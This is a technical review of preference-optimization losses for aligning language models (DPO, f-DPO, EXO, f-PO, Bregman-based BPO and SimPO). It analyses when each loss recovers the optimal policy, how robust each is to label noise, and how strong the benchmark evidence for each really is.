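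The derivation requires f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, so that the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability. Forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric divergence based on KL) meet both conditions, but total variation and the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², do not.

Changing f changes the optimal policy. With f(u) = −log u, which penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimal policy in the running example at β = 0.5 assigns probabilities of 0.717, 0.180 and 0.103 to A, B and C, compared with 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048 under the usual penalty. C keeps about twice as much probability because the new penalty is large when a policy gives very little probability to a response the reference would give.

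(Wang and colleagues first write the solution with a normalizer Z(x) dividing the whole expression instead of λ(x) inside it, and Kim and colleagues repeat that form in an appendix. It is correct only for the usual penalty. For f(u) = −log u and positive rewards, it would make worse responses more likely. The f-DPO loss comes from the correct form, so the slip does not affect it.)

Wang and colleagues designed f-DPO to recover the optimal policy of a different objective from DPO's, under the same kinds of assumptions. Kim and colleagues consider it a drawback that f-DPO gives up DPO's optimal policy, but someone who wants more varied responses may prefer f-DPO's objective.

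### EXO and f-PO change the distance to the target

Another option is to keep the target π* but change how the loss measures the policy's distance from it. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from the identity used earlier to solve the RLHF problem, which says that the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ π*), and their method, EXO, does this without reinforcement learning. They also show that DPO, extended from two responses to many and from hard labels to reward-based probabilities, minimizes KL(π* ‖ π_θ) as the number of responses grows.

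Both divergences are zero only at π*, so the choice between them matters when the policy cannot represent π*. KL(π* ‖ π_θ) is large if the policy gives too little probability to responses that are likely under π*. Minimising it spreads the policy over all the good responses, and perhaps over poor ones in between. Minimising KL(π_θ ‖ π*) instead penalises probability placed on responses that are unlikely under π*, so the policy can end up concentrated on one group of good responses. Ji and colleagues consider this second behaviour better for alignment. They also argue that policies do have limited capacity, citing a proof that autoregressive models cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref exp(r/β)/Z.

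To compute the loss, EXO draws K responses from the reference policy and scores them with a reward model. It turns the scores into K probabilities that add up to one, does the same with the policy's log-ratios, and takes the KL divergence between the two sets. A sum over K responses thus replaces the sum over all possible responses in Z(x). Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, extend the method to any f-divergence, with f(u) = u log u for EXO and f(u) = −log u for DPO. (They call DPO's divergence reverse KL, where Ji and colleagues call it forward KL.)

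This requires a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid. Both papers therefore offer a version for plain preference pairs. It sets K = 2 and replaces the reward-based probabilities with 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser, where ε is a small constant. Han and colleagues use 0.001. The loss for a pair becomes

(1 − ε) f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−m)/ε).

The trouble is that 1 − ε is not the probability that the winner would win again. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability q, the expected EXO loss is smallest when the margin for y₁ over y₂ is

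m = (2q − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε).

For A and B with ε = 0.001, this margin is log(999)/3, or about 2.30. At β = 1, the policy makes A about ten times as likely as B, whereas the optimal policy makes it twice as likely. The margin is linear in q but the log-odds are not, so adjusting β or ε can correct the margin for one value of q but not for all. IPO's target margin is the same up to a constant factor.

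### How far BPO's claim of uniqueness holds

Kim and colleagues rate these methods on three properties: optimality (the loss keeps DPO's optimal policy), simplicity (it needs no extra training compute) and generality (it allows many objectives). In their table, only BPO has all three. DPO lacks generality, f-DPO and the pairwise version of f-PO lack optimality, and the full version of f-PO lacks simplicity.

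Their criticism that the full version is optimal only with a true reward model and infinitely many samples is partly too strict. The reward model is necessary, but two samples per prompt are enough to place the minimum at π*. For any K, the divergence between the two sets of K probabilities is zero only if the sets are equal, and only π* makes them equal for every set of responses. Han and colleagues let K go to infinity in their theorem for a different purpose, to make the loss equal the divergence between the full policies. That is useful when the policy cannot reach π*.

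As a counterexample to pairwise f-PO, Kim and colleagues use Jeffreys' divergence, f(u) = (u − 1) log u, and drop the second term of the loss for simplicity. With M = σ(m), they write the loss as −log(M^(1−M)) and treat M^(1−M) as the probability the policy assigns to the observed label. It isn't a valid probability, because the values for the two possible labels should add up to one but add up to 1.41 at M = ½. For A and B, their formula puts the minimum at M = 0.467, which would mean that the policy prefers B. The actual minimum is at 0.597. Their conclusion is still correct, because this also differs from the right value, 0.667.

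The next table compares the losses when the data contain only A and B, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The optimal policy makes A twice as likely as B.

| Loss | Fitted probability of A divided by that of B |
|---|---|
| BPO: logistic (DPO), KLIEP or LSIF | 2.0 |
| f-PO, chi-squared, ε = 0.001 | 2.0 |
| f-PO, Jeffreys, second term dropped | 1.5 |
| f-PO, Jeffreys, ε = 0.001 | 4.1 |
| EXO, ε = 0.001 | 10.0 |
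| IPO | 1.4 |

The chi-squared row is an exception to the rating in Kim and colleagues' table. With f(u) = (u − 1)², the pairwise f-PO loss is smallest when σ(m) = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, which is 0.6663 for A and B. This choice keeps the optimal policy, apart from the small effect of ε. It also needs no reward model and is not DPO.

Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. As ε goes to zero, the chi-squared loss has the same minimum as (1 − σ(m))², the Brier score, a proper loss used to grade weather forecasts. The Brier score is also a BPO loss, up to a constant, with h(t) = 1/(2(1 + t)). In BPO, every strictly convex h is guaranteed to give a proper loss. f-PO has no such guarantee, so one has to check each f, and most of those that Han and colleagues list don't give proper losses.

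The rating also leaves out an advantage of EXO. With a reward model and many samples, EXO's gradient matches that of the RLHF objective even for a policy that can never reach π*. BPO has no such guarantee. Both methods are motivated by the case where the policy falls short of the target, and in that case we can't infer how good the resulting policy will be from the loss having the right minimum in theory.

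### Putting other model ratios into the loss

In BPO the generator and the model ratio are separate choices, so one can change what the policy is estimating and keep the rest of the loss. *TokenRatio* (2026), for instance, uses the same construction with ratios for individual tokens. For f-DPO, Kim and colleagues define

R_θ = exp(−β f′(u_w) + β f′(u_l)).

The logistic generator then gives the f-DPO loss, and other generators give new losses with the same target. The derivation still works because swapping the winner and the loser inverts this ratio, so h′(1/R_θ) can again replace the unknown term.

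They also use a ratio from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by the response's length and requires the winner to lead by a fixed amount γ:

R_θ = exp(−(β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) + (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) + γ).

Here |y| is the length of a response. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the first two terms but not of γ, so the new ratio is exp(2γ)/R_θ instead of 1/R_θ. When γ is nonzero, the proof does not apply, and the result itself fails. The data ratios for the two labellings of a pair always multiply to 1, while SimPO's ratios multiply to exp(2γ), so no policy can match both data ratios.

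The generator then affects the target even with unlimited data and capacity. Suppose again that A beats B two times in three, and let γ = 1. The difference between the two length-adjusted terms should converge to log 2, but it converges to about log 3.3 with the logistic generator (SimPO itself) and about log 1.6 with KLIEP. Han and colleagues, who also use SimPO's expression in f-PO, describe γ as a stand-in for the reference policy's own preference between the two responses, β(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)). The proof would hold with that quantity, because it changes sign when the labels are swapped, but a constant γ does not change sign.

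Kim and colleagues' ratio for pairwise f-PO, exp(f(σ(m))) − 1, has the same defect except when f(u) = −log u, where it reduces to exp(−m). With Jeffreys' divergence, the ratio at the start of training is 0.414 for both labellings of a pair, so the two ratios multiply to 0.17 rather than 1. Their best benchmark result, with the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, uses the SimPO ratio, so their optimality theorem does not cover it.

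## What the generator changes in the loss and its gradient

A BPO loss depends on a preference pair only through its margin m, because the model ratio is R = exp(−m). Losses of this kind are not new, since Tang and colleagues had already tried many functions of the margin in place of DPO's logistic. The Bregman derivation shows which margin losses have their minimum at the Bradley-Terry log-odds. Among those losses, the generator h determines how strongly a pair updates the policy at each margin, which matters when labels are scarce or wrong.

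### How hard a pair pushes

Let ℓ(m) = h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R) be the loss on one labelled pair. Differentiating with respect to R gives R h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R², and R itself changes at the rate −R as m grows. The slope of the loss in the margin is therefore −W, where

W(R) = R² h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call W the sample weight. It is positive because h is strictly convex, so every BPO loss falls as the margin grows. The gradient for the pair is

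−β W(R) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The bracket does not contain the generator h, so for a single pair the choice of generator affects only the size of the policy's step, not its direction. In a batch, the generator determines which pairs contribute most to the sum, so it can also change the step's direction.

Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion but measure the size of the gradient by the slope in R, which is W/R. This measure can mislead because, for DPO, it equals 1/(1 + R), which rises from ½ towards 1 as a pair becomes better separated, while DPO's push on that pair falls to zero.

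| Generator | Loss in terms of m | Sample weight W | W at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | R/(1 + R) | 1/2 |
| KLIEP | exp(−m) − m | 1 + R | 2 |
| LSIF | exp(−2m) − 2exp(m) | 2R² + 2/R | 4 |
| Basu | exp(−(λ+1)m) − (1 + 1/λ)exp(λm) | (λ+1)(R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ)) | 2(λ+1) |
| SBA | Basu's loss divided by s(λ+1) | (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s | 2/s |

Every margin m is zero at the start of training, so KLIEP's first gradients are four times as large as DPO's and LSIF's are eight times as large. A learning rate that suits DPO may be too high for them. Kim and colleagues therefore divide Basu's generator by s(λ + 1) and call the result scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its starting weight is 2/s for every λ. With s = 4, this equals DPO's starting weight of ½, but the two weights differ once m moves away from zero.

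In the dialogue experiments, the unscaled version failed to train at λ = 1.2 and above, while SBA still trained at λ = 3. This is a little surprising because the experiments used RMSprop, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes and so mostly cancels a constant factor. The gradient's absolute size presumably still mattered, for example through numerical overflow.

### A test for membership

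If we replace R by 1/R in the formula for W and multiply the result by R, the two terms change places and we get W(R) back. So W(R) = R · W(1/R). Going from R to 1/R reverses the sign of the margin, which means that every BPO loss satisfies

ℓ′(m)/ℓ′(−m) = exp(−m).

Conversely, any smooth loss ℓ that decreases in m and satisfies this equation is a BPO loss up to a constant. To see this, let W = −ℓ′ and let the generator satisfy h″(R) = W(R)/(2R²). Substituting this h″ into the formula for the sample weight returns W. To check whether a margin loss belongs to the family, we only need its slopes at m and −m.

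The test also fixes the minimum. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability q, and m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the expected loss is qℓ(m) + (1 − q)ℓ(−m). By the test, its slope is

|ℓ′(−m)| · [(1 − q) − q exp(−m)].

This is negative when m is below the Bradley-Terry log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and positive when m is above them. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at the log-odds, even if ℓ is not convex. Conversely, any smooth decreasing loss whose expected value has its minimum there for every q passes the test, so BPO contains every such loss.

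| Margin loss | ℓ′(m)/ℓ′(−m) | Best margin for A over B (q = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−m)) | exp(−m) | 0.693 |
| Exponential, exp(−m/2) | exp(−m) | 0.693 |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | exp(−2m) | 0.347 |
| Squared (IPO), (m − 1)² | (1 − m)/(1 + m) | 0.333 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 between −1 and 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(m)) | 1 | infinite |

The margin that minimizes the loss exp(−m) is wrong only in scale. It is half the log-odds for every preference probability q, so the loss recovers the policy that is optimal for 2β rather than β. No single change of β corrects the squared loss or the hinge loss for all q.

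The loss exp(−m/2) is SBA with λ = −0.5 and s = 4. Kim and colleagues used this λ for summarization and for their benchmark runs with larger models, and in some of the benchmark runs they mixed the loss with the logistic one. (A mixture of two losses that pass the test also passes.) The new objective in those runs is therefore an exponential margin loss, a type that Tang and colleagues had already considered.

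By the same test, different generators can give the same loss. For any generator h, the generator t·h(1/t) has the same sample weight as h, so KLIEP's t log t − t and the generator −log t both lead to exp(−m) − m. They would be different estimators if the two samples were separate, but BPO makes its second sample by swapping the labels of the first. For the same reason, SBA with λ is identical to SBA with −1 − λ, so values of λ below −0.5 give no new losses.

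Second, dividing W by DPO's weight R/(1 + R) gives a multiplier with the same value at m and −m. The generator therefore determines how much a comparison counts relative to DPO based only on the size of its margin, not on whether the label agrees with the policy.

### The connection to proper losses

Statisticians already had a more general condition of this kind. The loss for predicting a yes-or-no event is ℓ₁(p) if the event happens and ℓ₀(p) if it does not, where p is the predicted probability. When both functions are smooth, the loss is proper only if ℓ₁′(p)/ℓ₀′(p) = −(1 − p)/p. For preference pairs, we set p = σ(m), ℓ₁ = ℓ(m) and ℓ₀ = ℓ(−m), and the chain rule turns this condition into the test above.

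*Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* (Menon and Ong, 2016) connects the two problems through proper losses. It shows that the density-ratio methods KLIEP and LSIF both use losses for estimating class probabilities, and that minimizing essentially any such loss also minimizes a Bregman divergence to the true density ratio.

Their result covers more losses than pass the test. One reason is that a proper loss can treat the two outcomes differently, whereas a preference loss uses one function for both labels, so that ℓ₀(p) = ℓ₁(1 − p). The result also allows each loss to have its own link, the function that converts a model's score v into a probability. The slides *The hidden talents of logistic regression* give the link as 1/(1 + exp(−v)) for the logistic loss and 1/(1 + exp(−2v)) for the exponential loss exp(−v). Someone estimating a ratio can apply the appropriate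 link after training. In preference training, the policy itself is the output and its margin has to equal the log-odds without conversion, so only the logistic link works.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the squared loss among those that recover exact class probabilities. It does recover them if one converts the margin m to a probability with q = (1 + m)/2, but a policy trained directly on the squared loss still has the wrong probability ratios.

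*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appears to allow far more losses. It proves that for any strictly decreasing function of the margin and any strictly increasing link, some strictly proper loss contains the function. It concludes that a preference loss need not be convex and that people can design losses without committing to Bradley-Terry. Requiring the loss to decrease rules out IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond m = 1.

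The theorem fixes the loss for one preference label and constructs the loss for the other to match. With the logistic link, if the loss is exp(−m) when y₁ wins, the matching loss when y₂ wins is m, and the expected loss is minimized at the log-odds. But preference training applies the same function to both labels, so the loss when y₂ wins is exp(m), and the minimum moves to half the log-odds. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training with an arbitrary decreasing loss recovers the true preference probabilities.

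Many margin losses match some model of how people choose. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives q = ℓ′(−m)/(ℓ′(m) + ℓ′(−m)). If the right side increases with m, the loss recovers rewards under that choice model. For exp(−m), the model is q = σ(2m), which is Bradley-Terry with rewards on a different scale.

Zhou and colleagues also include SimPO's constant γ in their theory by letting raters decline to choose. With γ = 1, a rater facing two equally good responses would choose each with probability σ(−1), about 0.27, and decline 46% of the time. The usual dataset of winners and losers contains no cases where raters declined, so allowing raters to decline doesn't remove the problem that a constant γ creates for BPO.

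### Pairs that are already separated

The table below compares sample weights after scaling each loss so that its weight is ½ at the start of training.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 13.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
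| SBA, λ = 0.5 | 101 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.85 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 745 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 13.6 |

At m = 4 the policy already gives the observed label a probability of 98%, and DPO's gradient weight is close to zero. KLIEP's weight levels off at half its starting value, so its gradient still acts to widen the margin, however large the margin becomes. With λ above 0, the weight eventually rises. At λ = 0.5 it dips to 0.44 near m = 0.55, returns to 0.5 by about m = 1.2, and then grows exponentially.

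A loss is convex in m exactly when its weight never rises with m. The logistic loss, KLIEP and SBA with λ between −1 and 0 are all convex. LSIF stops being convex at about m = 0.23, and SBA with any λ above 0 stops being convex at some positive margin. As the slope calculation above showed, this does not move the minimum for a pair with many labels.

For a pair with only one label, no BPO loss has a minimum at a finite margin m, and the generator determines how the loss falls as m grows. The SBA loss with λ between −1 and 0 approaches a lower bound, as the DPO loss does. The losses for KLIEP, LSIF and SBA with λ above 0 fall without bound. The KLIEP loss falls in proportion to m, and the other two fall exponentially in m.

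Suppose the margin of such a pair moves freely, at a speed equal to W. In the time DPO takes to raise the margin from 0 to 1.8, exp(−m/2) raises it to 2.0, KLIEP raises it to 2.3, and SBA with λ = 0.5 sends it to infinity. A real model takes discrete steps and shares its weights among all pairs, so its margins would not follow this path exactly, but nothing in the SBA loss slows the margin down.

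Separated pairs also take up more of a batch's total weight under SBA with λ = 0.5 than under DPO. If half the pairs are at m = 4 and half at m = 0, the half at m = 4 accounts for 79% of the weight under SBA and 3% under DPO.

Kim and colleagues noticed that gradients sometimes became very large when R was small, so in the dialogue experiments they replaced any R below 0.01 with 0.01. The loss is then flat beyond m = 4.6, and a pair past that point contributes no gradient. The clipped loss has a lower bound and keeps the correct minimum for any comparison that the better response wins less than 99% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the weight rises to 2.5 and then drops to zero at the clip. The clip is therefore an important part of the method whenever λ is above 0, although it is not part of the theory.

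For separated pairs, *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead proposes a loss built from −z exp(−z), which has its minimum at m = 1 and a gradient that approaches zero as the margin grows. A single label then has a finite target margin, but that target is 1 whether the true preference is nearly unanimous or only slight. The loss also fails the membership test because it rises beyond m = 1.

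Menon and Ong argue that LSIF, which emphasizes accurate estimates of large ratios, is useful when a ranking must be most accurate at the top. On preference pairs, however, the largest ratios belong to the most lopsided comparisons. LSIF would therefore put the most emphasis on distinguishing, say, a 98% preference from a 99% one, where a single label per pair gives the least information.

### Wrong labels and the case for weighting confident pairs

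Suppose raters or data processing reverse each label with probability ε. If the true probability that A beats B is q, then A wins in a fraction q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε of the labels. With ε = 0.2, a true probability of 67% becomes 60% in the labels, and the log-odds fall from 0.69 to 0.41. If A and B are the only responses, every BPO loss has its minimum at this wrong value, so with unlimited labels no generator is more robust to this noise than another.

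With more than two responses, the noisy preferences also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the three-response example, the odds become 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C and 2.125 for A over C, where Bradley-Terry would require 2.25. No policy can match all three odds, so the generator affects the compromise among them, though only slightly in this example.

The generator's effect is larger during training on a limited dataset. Suppose the policy has learned from other examples to rank two responses correctly with a margin of 4, but the pair's label is reversed in the dataset, so that m = −4. Under every BPO loss, this pair has exp(4), or about 55, times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled pair at m = 4. The generator changes the mislabelled pair's weight relative to pairs near m = 0. Under DPO it has about twice their weight, and no pair can have more than that. Under SBA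 with λ = 0.5 it has 202 times their weight, so in a batch of 64 where the other 63 pairs are near m = 0, it would have about three times their combined weight.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless present the emphasis on confident pairs as a benefit of SBA. DPO is sensitive to data quality, they note, and earlier studies improved it by adjusting samples according to confidence. In their dialogue test, performance rose with λ up to a point and the margins spread out more widely, which they suggest as a reason for the gain. (Nguyen and colleagues chose SBA for a different purpose, to strengthen the push from pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser.)

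The problem with this argument is that the multiplier is symmetric. When the policy is confident, a label that agrees with it is probably right, and one that disagrees is more likely to be wrong. A filter for data quality would treat these cases differently, but SBA with λ = 0.5 multiplies DPO's weight by 103 in both. An upper limit on R would protect against the worst reversed labels, and Kim and colleagues set one, at 30 or 100, in their runs with SimPO's ratio. The argument also doesn't apply to their runs with λ = −0.5, where the weight falls as the margin grows.

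Even with correct labels, extra weight on large margins reduces precision, because the logistic generator is the most precise in large samples when the model is correctly specified. For example, suppose half of the pairs have true log-odds of 1 and half have log-odds of 4, and training only has to find one common scale for all the margins. To match DPO's precision in a large sample, exp(−m/2) needs 1.23 times as many labels, KLIEP 1.51 times and LSIF 1.69 times. The pairs with log-odds of 1 contribute almost nothing to the LSIF estimate. SBA could still help when the model is misspecified or training stops early, but experiments would have to show that.

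Someone mainly worried about reversed labels may do better outside the BPO family. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K. If a label flips with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

As long as ε is below ½, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the minimizer doesn't change. One-sided errors are no harder to handle, because swapping the order in which two responses appear makes the errors symmetric. The theory assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the responses, but real raters probably confuse similar responses more often than very different ones.

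No loss with this robustness can pass the membership test. Differentiating the symmetry condition gives ℓ′(m) = ℓ′(−m), so the ratio of slopes is 1 instead of exp(−m). Training with a symmetric loss recovers which response most raters prefer, but not the size of that majority. With the sigmoid loss, the best margin for A over B is infinite, even though a third of the labels favour B. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the ranking is correct, the trained policy earns a higher expected reward than the reference policy. This is a much weaker guarantee than reaching the optimal policy for a chosen β.

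They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a share of the labels reversed and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of comparisons with no added noise and 60.7% with 40% of labels reversed. The model trained with DPO won 60.3% and 55.5%. The widening gap fits the theory, but the sigmoid loss was already ahead without added noise, and all methods used β = 0.1 without separate tuning.

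A loss can also reduce the weight of badly misordered pairs without being fully symmetric. The Brier score does this within BPO, with a weight of only 0.07 at m = −4. The drawback is that correctly labeled pairs also get little weight when the policy badly misorders them.

Zhou and colleagues tested a similar change to the exponential loss exp(−m), capping it at a value a so that it flattens out for very negative margins. With a = 10, the weight at m = −4 falls from 55 to 0.46. They trained Gemma 2 2B with each version of the loss and had an automated judge compare the models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts. Averaged over two training runs, the model trained with the capped loss beat the one trained with the uncapped loss 53.0% of the time at a = 3 and 54.5% at a = 6, but only 44.6% at a = 10. They call the experiment a toy, and its mixed results do not show a clear benefit from the cap.

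## Experiments comparing the pairwise losses

In theory, every BPO loss has its minimum at the same policy. Any practical difference between generators must therefore come from limited data, limited model capacity or incomplete training, and only experiments can show how large it is. Kim and colleagues trained small models with DPO, f-DPO, f-PO and BPO under identical settings. They also trained two larger models with BPO and compared them mostly with other researchers' published scores.

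### Dialogue with a small model

The main comparison of losses uses Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 161,000 preferred replies, then trained a separate copy with each loss for one epoch at β = 0.1. They used GPT-4 to compare each copy's replies with the dataset's preferred replies, and separately with replies from the fine-tuned model. They also measured predictive entropy, which is higher when a model's responses are more varied.

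| Loss | Wins against preferred replies | Wins against fine-tuned model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 |
| f-PO, EXO's divergence | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.321 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 |
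| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 |

The chi-squared and Jensen-Shannon rows show the f-DPO and f-PO variants with the highest win rates. Both have higher quality than DPO but less variety, while forward KL has more variety but lower quality. SBA improves on DPO in both quality and variety. It also does better on two other measures of variety, one based on overlap between samples and the other on the share of distinct words in a response.

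Part of f-PO's drop in variety may come from using the same β for every loss. As the earlier two-response example showed, the pairwise f-PO loss with Jeffreys' or EXO's divergence is minimized by more lopsided probabilities than the optimal policy has, which makes text less varied. A larger β would partly offset this, so the table doesn't show how f-PO would perform with β tuned for it.

The same goes for DPO. Kim and colleagues plot DPO as a single point on a graph of win rate against entropy, but changing β would trace out a curve. SBA offers a better trade-off only if it lies above that curve.

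The win rates are also imprecise because each is based on only 200 verdicts. GPT-4 compared the two replies to each of 100 test prompts twice, with their order swapped the second time. SBA's lead over DPO is 17 verdicts (8.5 points), and its lead over the best f-PO variant is 5 (2.5 points). The standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 3.5 points if GPT-4's two verdicts on a prompt were unrelated and 5.0 points if they always agreed.

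The standard error of the difference between two models is then between 5 and 7 points, so SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO is 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors. All the models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably be more precise, but that would require the individual verdicts. The judge was also asked only which reply was more helpful, although the dataset covers harmlessness too.

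### Choosing λ

SBA's exponent λ determines how much weight the loss gives to pairs that the policy already separates widely. The 57.0% in the table is the best of eight values that Kim and colleagues tried. They give the win rates against preferred replies for both SBA and Basu's generator without the rescaling:

| λ | Basu, unscaled | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 0 | 48.5% | 53.5% |
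| 0.5 | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.2 | failed | 57.0% |
| 1.5 | failed | 53.5% |
| 2 | failed | 47.0% |
| 3 | failed | 46.0% |

Kim and colleagues mention no separate validation set, so they appear to have picked λ using the test results, which favours SBA. If all eight values of λ were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average exceed the true win rate by about 1.4 standard errors, or 5 to 7 points. The SBA scores have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which also looks like noise. DPO had no comparable search, although they chose the best of four settings for one of the f-DPO variants.

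On the other hand, the scores rise and fall fairly smoothly as λ changes, and all five values of λ from 0 to 1.5 beat DPO by at least 4 points. DPO's score of 48.5% doesn't look unlucky either, since SBA with λ = −0.5, which weights pairs much as DPO does, scored 48.0%. The measures of variety were also best at about the λ that gave the top score. The pattern across λ is therefore better evidence for SBA than its top score, but it comes from one dataset and one small model, and Kim and colleagues don't mention repeating any training run with a different random seed.

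Comparing the two columns of win rates also separates the effect of the loss's shape from that of its size. At λ = 0, both columns use the KLIEP generator, and SBA differs only in dividing the loss by 4. At λ = 1, both use the LSIF generator, and SBA divides the loss by 8. This division alone raised the win rate from 48.5% to 53.5% for KLIEP and from 50.5% to 56.5% for LSIF, so the scores in the main table understate how well those generators can perform.

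These gains are odd, since RMSprop should mostly cancel a constant factor. Either the factor affects training in some other way, perhaps through rare, very large gradients, or differences of 5 or 6 points can arise by chance. In the second case, much of SBA's lead over DPO could also be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also used SBA in f-DPO, keeping f-DPO's target policy and changing only the generator. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the win rate against preferred replies rose from 52.0% to 55.0% and entropy rose from 2.723 to 2.856. With forward KL, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.5%, but entropy fell from 3.354 to 3.237. Including the other measures, 9 of 10 results improved.

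But again, these results are for a selected λ, 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Averaged over the four values they tried, the gain in win rate is only about 1 point in each case. At λ = 1, which did very well with DPO's ratio, SBA scored about 3 points below the logistic loss with both divergences. Someone applying SBA to a new objective would need to tune λ again.

### Summarization

For the second task, Kim and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. They used 93,000 comparisons and β = 0.5, and reused the f-DPO and f-PO variants that had the best win rates on dialogue. The next table gives the results at a sampling temperature of 0.25.

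| Loss | Wins against preferred summaries | Wins against fine-tuned model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 63.0% | 0.276 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 46.0% | 60.5% | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.5% | 70.5% | 0.302 |
| BPO, SBA | 61.0% | 71.0% | 0.318 |

BPO leads DPO by 14 points in the first column. With 100 prompts judged twice, this is 2.0 to 2.8 standard errors, the strongest result in the small-model experiments. BPO was also ahead at all the other temperatures tested. Its lead over f-PO is less certain. It is 8.5 points against preferred summaries but only half a point, or one verdict, against the fine-tuned model.

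For summarization, Kim and colleagues set λ to −0.5, which makes the loss exp(−m/2). On dialogue, that setting did no better than DPO, and the values that did well put far more weight on widely separated pairs. So the results on the two tasks don't support a common explanation, such as that emphasizing confident pairs helps.

The result also differs from that of Tang and colleagues, who found that six margin losses did about equally well at summarization when each used its best β. Kim and colleagues used one β for every method. Although exp(−m/2) and DPO's loss have equal slopes at m = 0, they curve differently, so a β that suits one may not suit the other. Running DPO at several values of β would show how much of the 14-point difference remains when DPO uses its best one.

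### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

For larger models, Kim and colleagues used two public benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts against those of an opponent model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, selected from questions people asked on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. Its judge is also GPT-4 Turbo, but its opponent is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

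Automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate. As *TokenRatio* describes the calculation, one fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts,

P(model's answer wins) = σ(a + b·g(ΔL) + u_x),

where a is the model's general advantage over the opponent, ΔL is the difference in length, g is a function that limits the effect of extreme differences, and u_x accounts for the difficulty of prompt x. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the prompts gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

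The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with rated responses. In this test, BPO means SBA with λ = −0.5, using SimPO's length-adjusted ratio instead of DPO's ratio.

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 1,920 |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% | 2,000 |
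| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 1,777 |
| BPO with SimPO's ratio | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 1,881 |

Kim and colleagues described the 55.9% as the best score of any model built on Llama-3-8B. Most of the gain over DPO in length-controlled win rate comes from switching to SimPO, which adds 5.5 points, while switching the generator adds another 2.2. On Arena-Hard the two changes add 1.3 and 1.5 points. The raw win rate rises by 4.0 points, all from switching the generator. The experiments don't include a Llama run of BPO with DPO's ratio, which would have tested the generator in the setting that the optimality theorem covers.

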